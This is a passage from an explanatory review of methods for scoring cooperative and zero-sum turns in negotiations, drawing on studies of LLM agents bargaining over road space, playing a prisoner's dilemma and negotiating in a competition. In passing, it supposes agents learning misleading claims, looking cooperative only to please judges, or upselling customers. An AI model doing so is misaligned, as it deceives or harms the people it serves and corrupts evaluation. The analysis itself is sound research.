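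If negotiations have stages, a score should compare each move with what is normal at that point. A demand for everything may be routine positioning at turn 1 but could wreck a deal at turn 11. However, the stages of a long negotiation between people may not apply to AI agents that typically finish in about six turns, like those in the study of shared preferences described earlier.

Culture also affects how negotiators exchange information. According to Adair and Loewenstein, East Asian negotiators are less likely than North Americans to state their priorities directly and instead reveal them through a series of offers. In the running example, A could keep asking for delivery while B keeps asking for the price, until each notices what the other never gives up. This is another reason not to code all single-issue offers as competitive.

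Responding to contentious remarks in kind seems to make a negotiation's outcome more one-sided. Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998), in *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*, found that extreme distributive outcomes were related to how often negotiators reciprocated such remarks. A one-sided outcome is a different harm from a loss of joint gain, so a researcher would also have to measure the gap between the two payoffs to detect it.

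Brett and colleagues also tested three ways of breaking such a spiral and found that various communication strategies could stop it. *The Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power To Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999) turns these findings into practical advice. It describes disputes as cycling through talk of interests, rights and power, and considers when each is useful. Because a spiral can be stopped, it is a poor predictor of failure until the researcher has seen how the parties respond to it.

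Cooperative exchanges can also sustain themselves. Adair and Loewenstein cite work by Weingart and colleagues in which negotiators, once they were regularly exchanging information, became less and less likely to switch to tactics such as threats. They also cite several studies by Olekalns, Smith and others in which reciprocated integrative tactics predicted deals that created value, while reciprocated distributive tactics predicted poorer deals or none. Structural sequences, in which the reply uses a different type of tactic, can mark a shift between a cooperative and a competitive phase.

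These studies don't establish that the sequences caused the outcomes. Olekalns and Smith also found that negotiators' goals influence their tactics, with cooperative negotiators asking more questions and competitive ones making more threats. Those goals could affect the final deal directly, whatever the sequence of tactics.

An apparent recovery from hostility may also be a tactic. Adair and Loewenstein describe research on police interrogations in which intimidation followed by rational argument led suspects from low-context cultures to confess, but not those from high-context cultures. Someone who scored only the interrogator's turns would see a shift from hostility to reason, although both steps were meant to get a confession.

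### Bargaining over road space

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) looked for sequences in negotiations between language models. One agent represents all the self-driving cars on a road and the other represents all the human drivers. In each round, both agents publicly claim a share of the road and send a message. They also write a target share and a note that the other side can't see. If the public claims add up to 1 or less, each agent gets what it claimed. Otherwise they try again, for up to five rounds, and each extra round reduces the value of the result by 10%. If the claims are still incompatible after round five, the software divides the road in proportion to the number of vehicles on each side.

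Both agents used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The researchers varied the traffic, whether they gave agents background knowledge about traffic flow, and whether they told each agent to be aggressive or fair. Of the 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement.

Software recorded whether each agent raised, held or lowered its claim. Gemma also labelled each message with one of six attitudes:

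- **Acknowledge:** recognising the other side's point
- **Evidence:** giving reasons for one's own position
- **Ignore:** not engaging with the other side's point
- **Dismiss:** calling the other side's position wrong or unreasonable
- **Push:** trying to make the other side change its position
- **Threat:** warning that one will make things worse for the other side unless it changes

When a message fit more than one of the labels Threat, Push and Dismiss, it received the first that applied, in that order. The judge did not see later turns or the outcome, to guard against hindsight bias.

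Zhou and colleagues then counted the negotiations in which each of two patterns occurred at least once.

| Pattern | Definition | Agreements | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive reciprocity | Evidence or Acknowledge, answered with Acknowledge | 371 of 750 (49.5%) | 65 of 330 (19.7%) |
| Conflict escalation | Push or Dismiss, after which the other agent raises its claim | 20 of 750 (2.7%) | 330 of 330 (100%) |

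The transition probabilities suggest that changes in agents' claims mattered more than how they argued. After a Push, the other agent pushed back about equally often in agreements (43%) and breakdowns (42%), but it lowered its claim more often in agreements (52%) than in breakdowns (24%). The percentages for agreements are less reliable than they look because they must come from a small number of negotiations. Agents raised their claims in 42% of replies to a Push in agreements, yet such increases occurred in at most 20 of the 750 agreements.

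### Why every breakdown contained an escalation

Differences in negotiation length explain much of the contrast between 2.7% and 100%, which seems to make escalation an almost perfect predictor of failure. Every breakdown lasted five rounds, or ten turns, so the 330 breakdowns account for 3,300 of the study's 4,958 turns. The 750 agreements account for the other 1,658, or about 2.2 turns each.

An agreement takes at least two turns, so the 750 agreements needed at least 1,500. The other 158 turns make up 79 extra rounds, so at most 79 agreements went beyond the first round and at least 671 ended in it. Conflict escalation requires an agent to raise its claim, which it can't do in the first round because it has no earlier claim. Escalation was therefore impossible in at least 671 agreements. Among the agreements in which it was possible, it happened in at least 20 of 79, or 25%.

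Zhou and colleagues warn that the prevalence of their patterns may depend on how many opportunities each negotiation offered, and they present the results as associations only. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If a pattern has the same chance h of occurring at each of n opportunities, independently of the others:

chance of occurring at least once = 1 − (1 − h)^n

A five-round negotiation has eight turns in which an agent can raise its claim. With h = 0.25, the result is 90% for eight such opportunities and 44% for two, so the longer negotiation looks about twice as hostile even though the agents behave the same way.

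The rules of the game also link escalation to failure, because the agents agree when their claims add up to no more than 1, and raising a claim increases the sum. In one failed negotiation, the self-driving agent lowered its claim by 0.05 each round, from 0.85 to 0.65, but the human-driver agent raised its own by the same amount, from 0.30 to 0.50, so the total stayed at 1.15.

If the human-driver agent had kept its claim at 0.30 and the self-driving agent had made the same concessions, they would have agreed in round four. After the reduction for delay, that deal would have been worth 0.22 to the human-driver agent, compared with the 0.15 it received when the talks failed. The self-driving agent would have received 0.51 either way. The escalating claims therefore hurt the human-driver agent, but the result doesn't show that pushing or dismissive messages caused the failure.

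The instructions could have produced both the patterns and the outcomes. When both agents were told to be fair, 269 of 270 negotiations ended in agreement. When both were told to be aggressive, only 83 of 270 did. Combining these groups creates the same problem as combining the hostile and friendly pairs, because agents told to be fair probably send more courteous messages and also make compatible claims. A better comparison would be between agreements and breakdowns with the same instructions and the same traffic.

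### Correcting for length

The easiest way to correct for length is to divide the number of times a pattern occurs by the number of turns in which it could have occurred. For constructive reciprocity, this widens the difference between agreements and breakdowns. At least 371 of the 908 replies in agreements, or 41%, completed the pattern. The breakdowns contain 2,970 replies, and the pattern appeared in 19.7% of breakdowns. If each of those replies had the same independent chance of completing the pattern, that chance would be about 2.4%. Agreements showed more constructive reciprocity despite having far fewer opportunities for it, so length can't explain the difference, although the instructions might.

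A rate per turn still mixes early and late turns, and agents may behave differently as a deadline approaches. Researchers can instead compare only negotiations that are still open at the same point, since these have all had the same time in which to escalate. Suppose 100 negotiations remain open after round two, and an agent has escalated in 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 reach agreement in round three, compared with 30 of the other 60, the rates are 25% and 50%. Researchers can repeat the comparison after each round and combine the results, which is the basic idea of survival analysis.

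The researcher should also compare negotiations with similar gaps between the two parties' claims. Otherwise, hostile messages may appear to prevent agreement only because they are more common when the parties are far apart.

Cutting every dialogue to the same length doesn't work as well. Keeping only the negotiations that lasted at least three rounds would exclude most of the agreements in the road study and leave only unusually difficult ones.

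### Private notes and public messages

In the road study, the attitude in an agent's private note matched the one in its public message in only 44.5% of turns. Public messages labelled Evidence came with a private Evidence note 536 times, a Push note 236 times, an Acknowledge note 203 times and a Dismiss note 66 times. A researcher looking only at public messages could therefore record constructive reciprocity between two agents whose private notes were both hostile.

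Most of these differences were in presentation. Zhou and colleagues found that the private and public claims were usually identical in the common mismatches they examined. The exception was turns in which an agent dismissed the other side in private but acknowledged it in public. In 39.5% of those turns, the agent's public claim was lower than its private one.

The 44.5% match rate may overstate the difference between agents' notes and their messages. The judge had separate instructions for each, and for notes it had to set aside the agent's own plans and label only the agent's attitude to the other side. Labelling errors would lower the match further. If the true labels always agreed and the judge were right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the measured match would be only about 65%.

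An agent's notes are also not enough to determine what it is responding to. In one negotiation, the human-driver agent lowered its claim in the second and third rounds. The other agent wrote privately that these reductions suggested its partner was "not truly interested in a balanced agreement", but then lowered its own claim enough to close the deal.

### Testing responses with scripted partners

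Controlling the partner is a more direct way to find out whether an agent responds to it. Jung and colleagues had five small open models play a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Every game lasts 30 rounds, so differences in length can't affect the comparison.

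The researchers took four scripts from an experiment with people, two generous and two extortionate, and ran 50 games with each. The strongest versions decide whether to cooperate from what happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Extortionate partner cooperates | Generous partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Only the model cooperated | 54% | 100% |
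| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

The extortionate partner starts by defecting and the generous one by cooperating. Jung and colleagues then calculated two differences:

response to partner = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate partners

response to betrayal = cooperation rate after both cooperated − cooperation rate after only the model cooperated

| Model | Type | Response to partner | Response to betrayal |
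|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled 7B version) | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The researchers chose the model's partner, so the model's response to its partner has a clear causal interpretation. Its response to betrayal is weaker evidence because the model's own earlier choices partly determine how often each situation occurs.

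Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their partners, while ordinary instruction-tuned models comply passively. This generalisation is shaky because the study covers only five models. Olmo, a reasoning model, barely responds to its partner, and Gemma responds slightly more than Olmo.

Gemma, which was also the model in the road study, appeared to reciprocate in the road negotiations but hardly distinguished a generous partner from an extortionate one in the scripted games. The tasks are very different, so Gemma may reciprocate in conversation but not when it only chooses between two actions. Still, the contrast adds to the suspicion that the instructions in the road study produced much of the apparent reciprocity.

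A high score doesn't mean a model plays well. Against the strongly extortionate partner, a model that always cooperates would earn about 55 points over 30 rounds while its partner earns about 113, and a model that always defects would earn 30. Refusing to cooperate therefore earns fewer points, but it may be worthwhile if it teaches the partner to behave better. This experiment can't measure that benefit because the partner follows a fixed script and can't learn.

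Responsiveness also depends on the prompt. Qwen's reasoning often compared the payoffs for a single round, in which defecting always earns more, and ignored how its choice would affect later rounds. Jung and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. With this reminder, Qwen's response to partner rose from +0.53 to +0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The reminder made almost no difference to Llama.

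The researchers also told two of the five copies in each group to cooperate persistently and forgive occasional defections. Compared with groups in which no copy had this instruction, cooperation among the other three rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek, but fell by 9 for Gemma and more than 11 for Llama. Cooperative partners can therefore increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the model.

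The same approach would work for the running example. A researcher could keep the first three turns of the question dialogue fixed and write two versions of B's fourth turn. In one, B asks whether A could give up the rest of the price in exchange for the rest of delivery. In the other, B asks for the same trade but threatens to leave if A refuses. After running A's next turn a hundred times with each version, the researcher might find that A replies competitively in 15 runs after the question and 55 after the threat. A's instructions, the earlier turns and the proposed trade are the same in both versions, so the difference of 40 percentage points would be due to the threat.

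## Scoring a turn by how it changes the expected ending

The experiment just described compares A's next reply after a question with its next reply after a threat. If the researcher lets both versions run to the end and records what A and B each get, the comparison shows how B's turn affected the outcome. This is the idea behind the expected-effect definition of a cooperative move:

effect on A = A's expected payoff after the turn − A's expected payoff before it

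effect on B = B's expected payoff after the turn − B's expected payoff before it

A side's expected payoff is its average payoff over all the ways the conversation could still go, with a breakdown counted as its walk-away value. If both sides' points are on a common scale, a turn is cooperative when it raises the sum of their expected payoffs, and zero-sum when one side's expected gain equals the other's expected loss. A turn's wording, motive and offers affect its score only by changing what is likely to happen next.

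Suppose A and B are close to the best joint deal. They have a 90% chance of agreeing on 70 points each, so each expects 63. A then threatens to leave unless it gets 30% of the price as well as all of delivery. A deal on those terms is worth 79 to A and 49 to B, but they have only a 60% chance of reaching it.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 126 |
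| After the threat | 0.6 × 79 = 47.4 | 0.6 × 49 = 29.4 | 76.8 |
| Effect | −15.6 | −33.6 | −49.2 |

A's demand lowers both sides' expected scores, although its terms alone look like a transfer from B to A. The terms give A 9 more points and B 21 fewer. At the old 90% chance of a deal, they would have raised A's expected score by 8.1 points and lowered B's by 18.9. But the demand also makes a breakdown more likely, which lowers A's expected score by 23.7 points and B's by another 14.7.

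The same threat would benefit A if B were more likely to give in. A breaks even when the chance of a deal is about 80% (63/79), and above that it gains at B's expense. Above about 98% (126/128), the threat also raises the joint expectation, because it removes most of the original risk of a breakdown. The turn's score therefore depends heavily on a probability the researcher has to estimate.

### Estimates and baselines

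A researcher can estimate it by copying the conversation up to the turn, having simulated agents finish it many times, and averaging the payoffs, then doing the same with the turn included. With 100 continuations before the threat and 100 after it, the standard error of the effect on A is about 4.4 points, so a loss of 15.6 points is easy to detect. Small effects require many more continuations. If payoffs vary as much as they did before the threat, the researcher needs about 400 on each side for a 3-point gain to be two standard errors from zero.

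A trained predictor takes less computation, since scoring a turn requires only two predictions. It learns from finished conversations to estimate the ending from a partial transcript, so it may be unreliable on tactics that were rare in those conversations. A third option is to use a counterpart that follows rules the evaluator knows, so the evaluator can calculate the chances directly.

The researcher also has to choose a baseline. If the first set of continuations starts just before A's turn, a simulated A takes that turn, and the baseline is the average result of what it would say. Suppose asking a question leads to an expected joint gain of 120, repeating the offer leads to 100, and making a threat leads to 60. If the simulated A asks a question 50% of the time, repeats its offer 30% of the time and makes a threat 20% of the time, the baseline is 102 and repeating the offer scores −2.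 If it makes a threat 80% of the time and does each of the others 10% of the time, the baseline is 70 and repeating the offer scores +30.

An agent compared with its own habits can therefore earn credit for being less hostile than usual. To compare agents fairly, the researcher should use the same simulated speaker as the baseline for all of them. Another baseline is the best available turn, which here is the question. No turn can then score above zero, and repeating the offer scores −20.

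### Questions, apologies and shared credit

Unlike classifying offers by payoff, this method can score a turn that contains no offer. Suppose A and B have a 20% chance of finding the trade worth 70 each, a 70% chance of settling for the even split and a 10% chance of no deal, so each expects 49. B then asks which issue matters more to A. If the question raises the chance of the trade to 60% and lowers the chance of the even split to 30%, each expects 57, and the question scores +8 for both.

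An apology can also be scored. Suppose that after its threat, A apologises for its tone but keeps its demand, and the chance of a deal rises from 60% to 75%. A's expectation rises by about 11.9 points and B's by 7.4, although A has conceded nothing. The apology repairs only part of the damage, and over both turns A still loses about 3.8 points and B loses 26.3.

Turns often depend on each other, which makes it hard to divide the credit. B's question is useful only if A answers. If A always answers such questions, the estimate rises by 8 as soon as B asks, and A's answer scores nothing because the estimate already included it. If A answers only half the time, the question scores 4 and the answer scores another 4. So a reliably honest agent would earn less for the same answer than an evasive one.

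Adding up the scores creates another problem. The table below gives invented estimates of the expected joint gain after each turn of the question and threat dialogues.

| Turn | Question dialogue | Change | Threat dialogue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | | 90 | |
| 1 (A) | 110 | +20 | 70 | −20 |
| 2 (B) | 122 | +12 | 50 | −20 |
| 3 (A) | 130 | +8 | 40 | −10 |
| 4 (B) | 136 | +6 | 60 | +20 |
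| 5 (A) | 138 | +2 | 135 | +75 |
| 6 (B) | 140 | +2 | 140 | +5 |

As with payoff changes, the total depends only on the start and the end, so it is 50 in both dialogues. Adding up only A's turns is worse, because A scores 30 in the question dialogue and 45 in the threat dialogue, even though A twice demanded everything in the threat dialogue before making the offer that ended the standoff. The falls are more informative, since they total zero in the question dialogue and 50 points in the threat dialogue.

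### A counterpart with known rules

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, in which the agent under test negotiates a single price, as buyer or seller, with a program that follows fixed rules. Each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds. The program has a price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, all hidden from the agent but known to the evaluator. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them.

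If an offer is within the counterpart's limit, the chance that the counterpart accepts it is:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 6f + u − 2(1 − √(k/K)) + s

Here f is how far the offer is on the good side of the counterpart's limit, as a share of the permitted price range. The counterpart's urgency, u, ranges from 0 to 1, and k is the current round out of K. The term s depends on the counterpart's stance and on how the agent has been conceding.

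Suppose an agent has held its price until round five of ten, its offer is better than the counterpart's limit by a tenth of the range, and the urgency is 0.5. With one of the benchmark's settings for s, the chance of acceptance is 71% if the counterpart is conciliatory, 63% if it is neutral and 50% if it is aggressive. The evaluator therefore knows how much better holding firm is against a conciliatory counterpart than against a neutral or aggressive one.

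Zhang and colleagues extend this to the value of making an offer at any point. For each possible type of counterpart, they calculate:

value = chance of acceptance × agent's payoff + chance of a counter-offer × value of continuing

They then average over the types, weighted by how likely each is given the conversation so far. A walkout adds nothing because its payoff is zero. Subtracting the value of the best available action would give a score for every turn. However, Zhang and colleagues use the calculation only to build a reference negotiator and compare its final results with the agents'. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 76% of the reference negotiator's surplus and GPT-4o-mini 22%.

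The agent's price and its stated beliefs about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance are the diagnostics that work turn by turn. The error in the frontier models' beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, even as the models saw more of the counterpart's behaviour. Correct information also barely helped some of the models. Given the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type, Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap to the reference negotiator.

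The published values cover only the agent's side, but the evaluator could calculate the counterpart's as well. Since the parties are negotiating only the price, a turn can change the expected joint gain only by changing the chance of a deal.

An apology would not change that chance, because the equations for accepting, leaving and making counter-offers use the agent's prices but not its words. Zhang and colleagues say that messages may influence the counterpart through the cues that set its tone, but those cues never change its price or decision. TERMS-Bench is therefore suitable for scoring the agent's offers, but not its questions, apologies or threats.

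It does show that the counterpart's words can affect the agent. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts that had the same pricing rules but differed in whether their tone revealed their stance. All 13 models got less surplus when the tone revealed the stance, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, although for four of them the difference could be chance. The researchers think that warm wording led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle.

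### The simulated partner

The calculation is exact when the counterpart's behavior is known, but real partners may behave differently. Suppose the simulated B gives in to A's threat 95% of the time instead of 60%. A's expected payoff then rises from 63 to about 75, while B's falls to about 47. The same threat now benefits A at B's expense, and a researcher who tried only one simulated partner would miss that the threat's effect depends on the partner.

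Language models can play more varied partners than a fixed program, but they also make mistakes. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), which generates possible continuations of online discussions to predict how they will end, reports that the model often wrote turns for the wrong speaker. A simulated partner may also forgive too easily, which is harder to notice and would make threats look less harmful than they are.

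Researchers can check for this by following the estimates through real conversations. A good estimate already accounts for everything predictable, so its changes should average about zero over many conversations. If the estimates tend to fall as real conversations go on, the simulated partners are probably too agreeable. Researchers should check conversations that contain threats separately, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall average.

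### Conversations without payoffs

Disputes, debates and everyday conversations rarely come with payoff tables, but participants, outside judges or a judge model can rate how well each person achieved their goal. In SOTOPIA, a role-play environment for language models, two agents receive a scenario and private goals. A judge model then rates how well each agent achieved its goal, along with six other qualities, such as whether the agent maintained the relationship and kept its secrets. With ratings like these, a turn's effect is how much it changes each side's expected rating.

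In these conversations, a turn is zero-sum in a looser sense if it moves one side closer to its goal by moving the other further from its own. The sizes of these changes are hard to compare because two people may not mean the same thing by a rating of 8, but it is still useful to know whether each side gained or lost. In the jersey dispute described earlier, the buyer may help both sides by offering to delete a review in return for a partial refund. Threatening to post more reviews may make the refund more likely but damage the seller's reputation, and calling the seller a liar could hurt both sides.

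The researcher's choice of goals can determine in advance whether a turn counts as cooperative. If a debate must have one winner and each side's goal is to win, anything that raises one side's chances lowers the other's by the same amount. A clarifying question can count as cooperative only if the researcher also scores a goal the debaters share, such as helping the audience understand the issue.

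In an ordinary conversation with an AI assistant, the user may be the only party with something at stake. If the assistant gives a student a poor explanation, the student loses, but nobody gains. But if a shop's AI assistant talks a customer into an unnecessary upgrade, the shop gains what the customer wastes, so the researcher has to include the shop as a party even though it never speaks.

### Forecasting hostility

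Researchers have built models to forecast whether an attempt at persuasion will succeed, what a team will decide and how a therapy session will turn out. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) began a line of work on predicting whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack. It used only the first exchange, but the model in *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019) updates its forecast after every comment, so each turn can be scored by how it changes the forecast.

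Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, improved the forecasts with a pretrained language model and tried to train it to give earlier warnings. The training produced earlier warnings on high-quality data, with a slight loss of accuracy, but seriously hurt performance on noisier data.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Half of the discussions ended in a personal attack. The best model, Gemma2 9B, classified 71% of the discussions correctly but gave a false warning in 34% of the discussions that stayed civil. The paper also measured how often models withdrew a warning by the end of a discussion. Gemma2 did so correctly in 8.4% of all discussions and wrongly in 6.6%, so its withdrawals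 were right only slightly more often than they were wrong.

Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, measure the effect of a comment as the change in the forecast:

drop in tension = forecast chance of an attack before the comment − forecast chance after it

If a reply lowers the forecast from 70% to 50%, its score is 0.2. An experimental tool called ConvoWizard applies a similar idea to unsent messages, showing users whether a draft is likely to escalate the discussion.

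These scores are hard to validate for individual turns because, as Tran and colleagues explain, someone would have to judge at every moment whether the conversation was heading for an attack, which is highly subjective. Models therefore learn from how whole conversations end. They usually train on everything up to the last comment before the outcome, which, according to Kim and colleagues, teaches them to detect immediate tension rather than to recognize how a conversation might recover.

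People seem better than models at anticipating a recovery. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read discussions one comment at a time and decide when to warn of an attack. In their second round, the volunteers gave false warnings in 16% of the civil discussions, compared with 36% for the best model on the same sample. They were also more cautious about warning overall, and caught 56% of the discussions that ended in an attack. The forecast risk of an attack fell immediately after 61% of the model's warnings but only 24% of the volunteers'. But the researchers left out cases where the next comment was the attack itself or the last in the discussion, so these two figures probably make recovery look more common than it was.

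They then added simulated replies to the model. When the system is about to give a warning, a language model writes ten possible next comments, and the system waits if at least eight of them bring the forecast back below the warning level. False warnings fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the system caught fewer attacks, 68.4% instead of 76.1%. Waiting at random reduced false warnings less, to 30.2%, and lowered accuracy to 69.4%, so the content of the simulated replies helped.

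The system simulates only one comment ahead. If every simulated reply led to ten more, it would need 100 replies for the second step and 1,000 for the third. Running ten separate conversations to the end would take much less computation, although errors in the simulation could accumulate.

A forecast of hostility still can't show whether a turn was zero-sum, because it gives one number for the whole conversation. A polite swindler would score well, while two colleagues who argue heatedly and find a better plan might score badly. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to forecast separately how well each person will achieve their goal.

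### Training agents on turn scores

Developers can also use turn scores to train agents. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They first had GPT models role-play SOTOPIA scenarios with each other. GPT-4o then read each finished dialogue and rated how much every utterance had contributed to the speaker's goal, from 0 to 1. The reward was:

reward = final goal score × contribution rating

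They calculated similar rewards for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, then rescaled all three rewards and averaged them. A second model learned to predict each utterance's averaged reward from the conversation up to that utterance, without seeing the ending. Its predictions served as the rewards for training the agent.

Unlike the expected-effect method, this one does not estimate the ending before and after the utterance. Before rescaling, a mediocre remark rated 0.3 in a dialogue that scored 9 gets a reward of 2.7, while the best possible remark in a dialogue that scored 2 gets 2. A threat that ruins the conversation cannot get a lower reward than a remark that contributes nothing. The prediction step partly corrects for luck, since the model learns the average reward for similar remarks in similar situations, including the times they failed.

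The table shows goal scores on the benchmark's 14 hardest scenarios. The partner was always a copy of Qwen trained to imitate GPT-4o, and GPT-4o judged the results.

| How the agent learned | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the final goal score | 5.61 |
| Goal rewards for each utterance | 7.21 |
| Relationship rewards for each utterance | 7.24 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge rewards combined | 7.81 |

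Giving every utterance the same reward made the agent worse than imitation alone, so separating the useful turns from the rest seems worthwhile. Rewarding only the relationship worked about as well as rewarding only the goal. Friendliness may help agents achieve their goals, or GPT-4o may score friendly agents more generously.

The ratings were useful only when GPT-4o could see the whole dialogue. When it rated each utterance without seeing the later turns, the trained agent scored 6.69, about the same as with imitation alone. The later turns contain evidence of what an utterance achieved, although a judge that knows the ending can also distort a measurement, as discussed earlier.

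With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, slightly above the 6.97 that GPT-4o scored in the same role. On the full set of 90 scenarios it scored 8.31, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and an agent trained with another method (8.41).

Yu and colleagues argue that the agent didn't simply learn to please its judge, because the improvement held with five different partners and five judge models. The human ratings are less reassuring:

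| Agent | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal rewards only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters saw an improvement over the earlier method, but adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised their rating by only 0.09, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o's. Agreement between judge models isn't enough to confirm the larger gain, because the models may all favor the same phrases.

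The goal reward also ignores whether the partner achieved its goal. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can get an agent a better result in a negotiation, and an agent rewarded for its own success might learn to make such claims. The same problem appears in the running example if B gives in to A's threat 95% of the time. The threat then scores about +12 if A is rewarded for its own expected payoff, but about −4 if A is rewarded for the joint expectation, which falls from 126 to about 122.

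Rewarding changes in the expected ending would prevent one kind of gaming. An agent rewarded for every cooperative-looking turn could keep asking about its partner's priorities. If the reward is instead the change in an accurate estimate of the ending, the agent gets nothing for repeating a question once it knows the answer. But if the estimate rises whenever the agent sounds warm, the agent will learn to sound warm. Researchers can detect this by pairing the trained agent with unfamiliar partners, including people, in games with known payoffs. If its turn scores have risen but the payoffs haven't, the agent has only learned to look cooperative.

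## What process scores have shown about AI negotiators

An agent that has only learned to look cooperative could still get better results than a hostile one, if its counterparts respond to how it talks. The largest test of this is a competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports 180,098 negotiations between AI agents instructed by 278 people in more than 40 countries. The journal PNAS published the study in 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

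All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation and follow only the participant's instructions, so that differences between agents would come from those instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role.

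### Warmth and dominance

GPT-4.5 read each participant's instructions and scored them from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and advocating for one's own interests. An agent could score high or low on both. One of the researchers also scored a random fifth of the instructions, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

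These scores describe what participants asked for, which may differ from how the agents behaved. Automated analysis of the transcripts showed that warmer agents thanked their counterparts more often, asked more questions and used more positive language. But the two scores together explained only 8% of the variation in thanks and 6% of the variation in questions.

The table uses the published regressions to compare an agent that scores 80 for warmth with an equally dominant agent that scores 20. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

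| Exercise and measure | All negotiations | Completed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Table, agent's own gain | +$7 | −$7 |
| Chair, agent's own gain | +$4 | −$1* |
| Employment, agent's own points | +134 | −40 |
| Employment, both sides' points | +406 | +4* |
| Rental, agent's own points | +271 | −107 |
| Rental, both sides' points | +626 | −8* |

Warmth and dominance explain about 1% or less of the variation in these results, because individual negotiations differ so much. The average effects are still large. In the rental exercise, the 271-point effect is larger than the standard deviation of the agents' average scores (208).

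Warm agents did better overall than colder agents because they reached more deals, though they usually got less from the deals they made. Vaccaro and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

The evidence on dominance is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the chair negotiation, an agent that scored 60 points higher for dominance gained about $4 more, but in the table negotiation dominance made no clear difference. In the main regressions, an agent's dominance had no statistically significant effect on its chance of a deal in any of the four exercises, although Vaccaro and colleagues say that dominant agents tended to cause impasses. When they added the counterpart's traits, a dominant counterpart made a deal less likely only in the table negotiation.

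An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan, other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value too. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Vaccaro tells Walsh that many participants had expected ruthlessness to work. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first-round results.

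### Several scores that mostly count deals

The competition scored agents on how much value they created as well as how much they claimed, but the value-creation score is a poor measure of whether they found good trades. Two agents negotiating a contract got 500 points each, or 1,000 combined, if they failed to agree. A completed rental deal was worth about 5,500 points combined, and this total typically varied by only about 260. An agent's average value-creation score therefore depended mainly on how often it reached a deal.

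We can check this by assuming that every completed deal was worth the same. The table shows the range of average totals that the agents' deal rates alone would then produce.

| Exercise | Lowest and highest deal rate | Totals predicted from deal rates | Actual totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 44%, 84% | 2,448 to 3,764 | 2,457 to 3,772 |
| Rental | 39%, 87% | 2,755 to 4,915 | 2,708 to 4,891 |

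The predictions are almost exactly right. Vaccaro and colleagues take the wide range of totals as a sign of how much integrative skill matters, but nearly all of that range comes from whether the agents reached a deal. In the running example, this would be like comparing agents whose deals, when they reach them, are almost always similar. To find out which agents found better trades, a researcher would have to report the joint gain of completed deals separately.

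The counterpart's satisfaction has the same problem. Across all rental negotiations, the warmer agent in the comparison above left its counterpart about half a point more satisfied, but among completed deals, where ratings averaged about 5.6, the difference was about 0.02 points. The agents themselves supplied these ratings. In a separate check, an AI agent read 228 transcripts of negotiations involving people and rated them from each person's point of view. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own.

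### Whether warmth is cooperation

The researchers' definition of warmth covers both a friendly tone and attention to what the other side needs, which can have very different effects. In the running example, complimenting B loses A no points and reveals nothing, while asking what B needs can lead to the trade worth 70 points to each side. A single warmth score can't show which of the two helped the warm agents.

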